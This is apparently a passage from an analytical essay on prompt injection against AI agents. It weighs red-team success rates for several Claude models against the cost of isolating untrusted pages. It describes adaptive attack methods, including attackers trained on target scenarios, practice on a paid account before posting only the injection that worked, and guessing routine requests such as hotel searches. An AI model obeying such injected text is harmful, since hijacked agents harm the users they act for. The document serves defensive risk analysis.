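With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios or against Fable 5.1 in 110, with ten attempts per scenario. These agents could still read whole pages, so they avoided the information loss that comes with typed answers or masking. Even without safeguards, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in a computer-use test that let the attacker refine its attacks.

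Anthropic also argues that its adaptive tests give attackers unrealistic help. The attackers can train on the same scenarios they will attack and get up to 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how the target agent works, and repeated failures make them easier to notice.

However, the model achieved the perfect score with the help of a detector and a check on its actions. The Decoder notes that Opus 5 alone had an attack success rate of 3.7%. The sample is also small. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real situations, attacks could succeed in as many as 2.3% of such situations and a test of this size would still record no successes about one time in 20. More importantly, the attacks in the 110-scenario test were developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and then reused on later models. An attacker who worked on Fable 5.1 directly might do better.

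The sceptics' best evidence comes from the same system card. Gray Swan built a stronger automated attacker for coding tasks and trained it on 40 scenarios. The attacker then had 200 attempts at each of those same scenarios.

| Model | Successful attempts, no detector | Scenarios with a success, no detector | Successful attempts, with detector | Scenarios with a success, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
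| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

The original Opus 5 card reported that an earlier version of this attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts across 40 coding scenarios. A better attacker could succeed far more often than that figure suggests. The detector reduced the share of attempts that succeeded, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in nearly every scenario.

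Part of this weakness comes from how Anthropic's products combine models. When a classifier suspects that a request involves hacking, the software can pass it to the older Opus 4.8. In the Fable 5.1 test, every successful attack came through this fallback, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. This is encouraging for Fable 5.1, although the attacks it faced may have been easier to resist because the classifier had sent the most suspicious requests to Opus 4.8. It makes little difference to the user which model the attacker fooled. Some attacks also succeeded against Opus 5 on requests it handled itself.

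A fixed benchmark can go out of date even without a stronger attacker. When Gray Swan's test grew from 28 scenarios to 37, the attack success rate against Opus 5 for 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. The newer test also included fallbacks, but Anthropic found that these didn't reduce the Fable models' robustness on it, so the new scenarios and attacks probably account for most of the increase.

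In both Nasr and colleagues' tests and those in *BrowseSafe++*, adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones. Outside the benchmarks, four research teams broke AI agents, including Claude for Chrome, within ten days in July (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). These demonstrations can't show how often attacks succeed, but they show that people were still finding new ones.

Anthropic's point about unrealistic help is also weaker than it seems, because an attacker can subscribe to the same product, practise on their own account, and post only the injection that worked. The victim doesn't see the earlier failures. The attacker still has to guess what the victim will ask for, but some requests, such as finding a well-reviewed hotel, are easy to guess.

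The sceptics also argue that rare failures add up. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it described even a 1% attack success rate as a meaningful risk. Suppose agents read a billion pages a day (an invented figure) and eight pages in a million contain an injection, the rate Khodayari and colleagues found in their search. If 0.1% of those injections succeeded, there would be eight hijackings a day, and if half succeeded, there would be 4,000. Most real injections are pranks, so the harm would usually be small, but an attacker needs only a few victims to profit.

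The optimists are probably right about most of the crude injections now on the web, which a good model with safeguards will almost always resist. The sceptics are more convincing about agents that a skilled attacker would find worth targeting. Neither argument shows that every page needs isolation, because that depends on how much harm a successful attack could do.

### When isolating a page is worth the cost

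Consider a task that requires reading one untrusted page. Let q be the chance that the page contains an injection able to harm this user, r the reduction in attack success that isolation brings, and L the average loss from a successful attack. Let c be the cost of isolation. Isolating the page is worthwhile on average if

q × r × L > c.

The following numbers are invented, except for the price of the model:

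- The quarantined model has to read a 5,000-token page once more than an ordinary agent would. At the $8 per million input tokens given in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), this costs 4 cents.
- The user values the delay at 1 cent.
- Isolation makes the task fail 2% more often, and each failure wastes $5 of the user's time, for an average of 10 cents.

The total is 15 cents. Lost usefulness makes up two-thirds of it, so a cheaper quarantined model would help only a little. If isolation stops every harmful attack, the average loss has to exceed these amounts before it pays for itself:

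| Chance of a harmful injection | Attack success without isolation: 0.1% | 2% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 page in 10,000 | $1,500,000 | $75,000 | $3,000 |
| 1 page in 100 | $15,000 | $750 | $30 |

The three success rates roughly match a single Gray Swan attack on Fable 5.1, a browser attack on Opus 5 without safeguards, and the stronger coding attacker. The chance that an agent encounters an injection is harder to estimate. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites a report by the security company Check Point in which detections of indirect injection approached 1% of observed prompts by May. Some of these detections may be false alarms, and prompts aren't the same as web pages. One in 100 is therefore probably too high for ordinary browsing, but it may be reasonable for an agent that reads email from strangers.

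An agent that searches for hotels and has no access to private data might cause a $50 loss by recommending a poor hotel. Isolation isn't worth 15 cents in five of the table's six cases, and typed answers wouldn't reliably prevent a poor recommendation. If the agent can make a $2,000 non-refundable booking, isolation is worthwhile in the two cases where injections are frequent and succeed at least 2% of the time.

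The result is very different for a company's email assistant. Cross cites an IBM estimate of $5.89 million for the average breach caused by prompt injection. At that price, isolation pays for itself in every case in the table, even for a very robust model on pages that are rarely hostile. The estimate probably overstates the loss from a typical successful injection, because small incidents are less likely to become recorded breaches. But if the loss were a quarter as large, isolation would still pay for itself in every case except rare injections with a 0.1% success rate, where it would fall just short.

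Scale alone doesn't change the comparison. If a company's agents read a million times as many pages, the expected loss and the cost of isolating those pages both grow a millionfold. But scale also attracts better attackers, who can use one successful injection against many people. A single attack could raise both q and r for all of them at once, and the company might face thousands of claims in the same week. A per-page average doesn't reflect this risk, so a company that couldn't survive such a week should isolate more pages than the formula suggests.

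The estimate of attack success also matters far more than small savings in the cost of isolation. Raising the estimate from 0.1% to 50% lowers the break-even loss 500-fold, and both rates come from tests of the same model. A developer who can't tell which rate is more accurate can reduce L instead. With a spending limit of $200 and no access to private data, the hotel agent would need isolation only if harmful injections were common and very likely to succeed.
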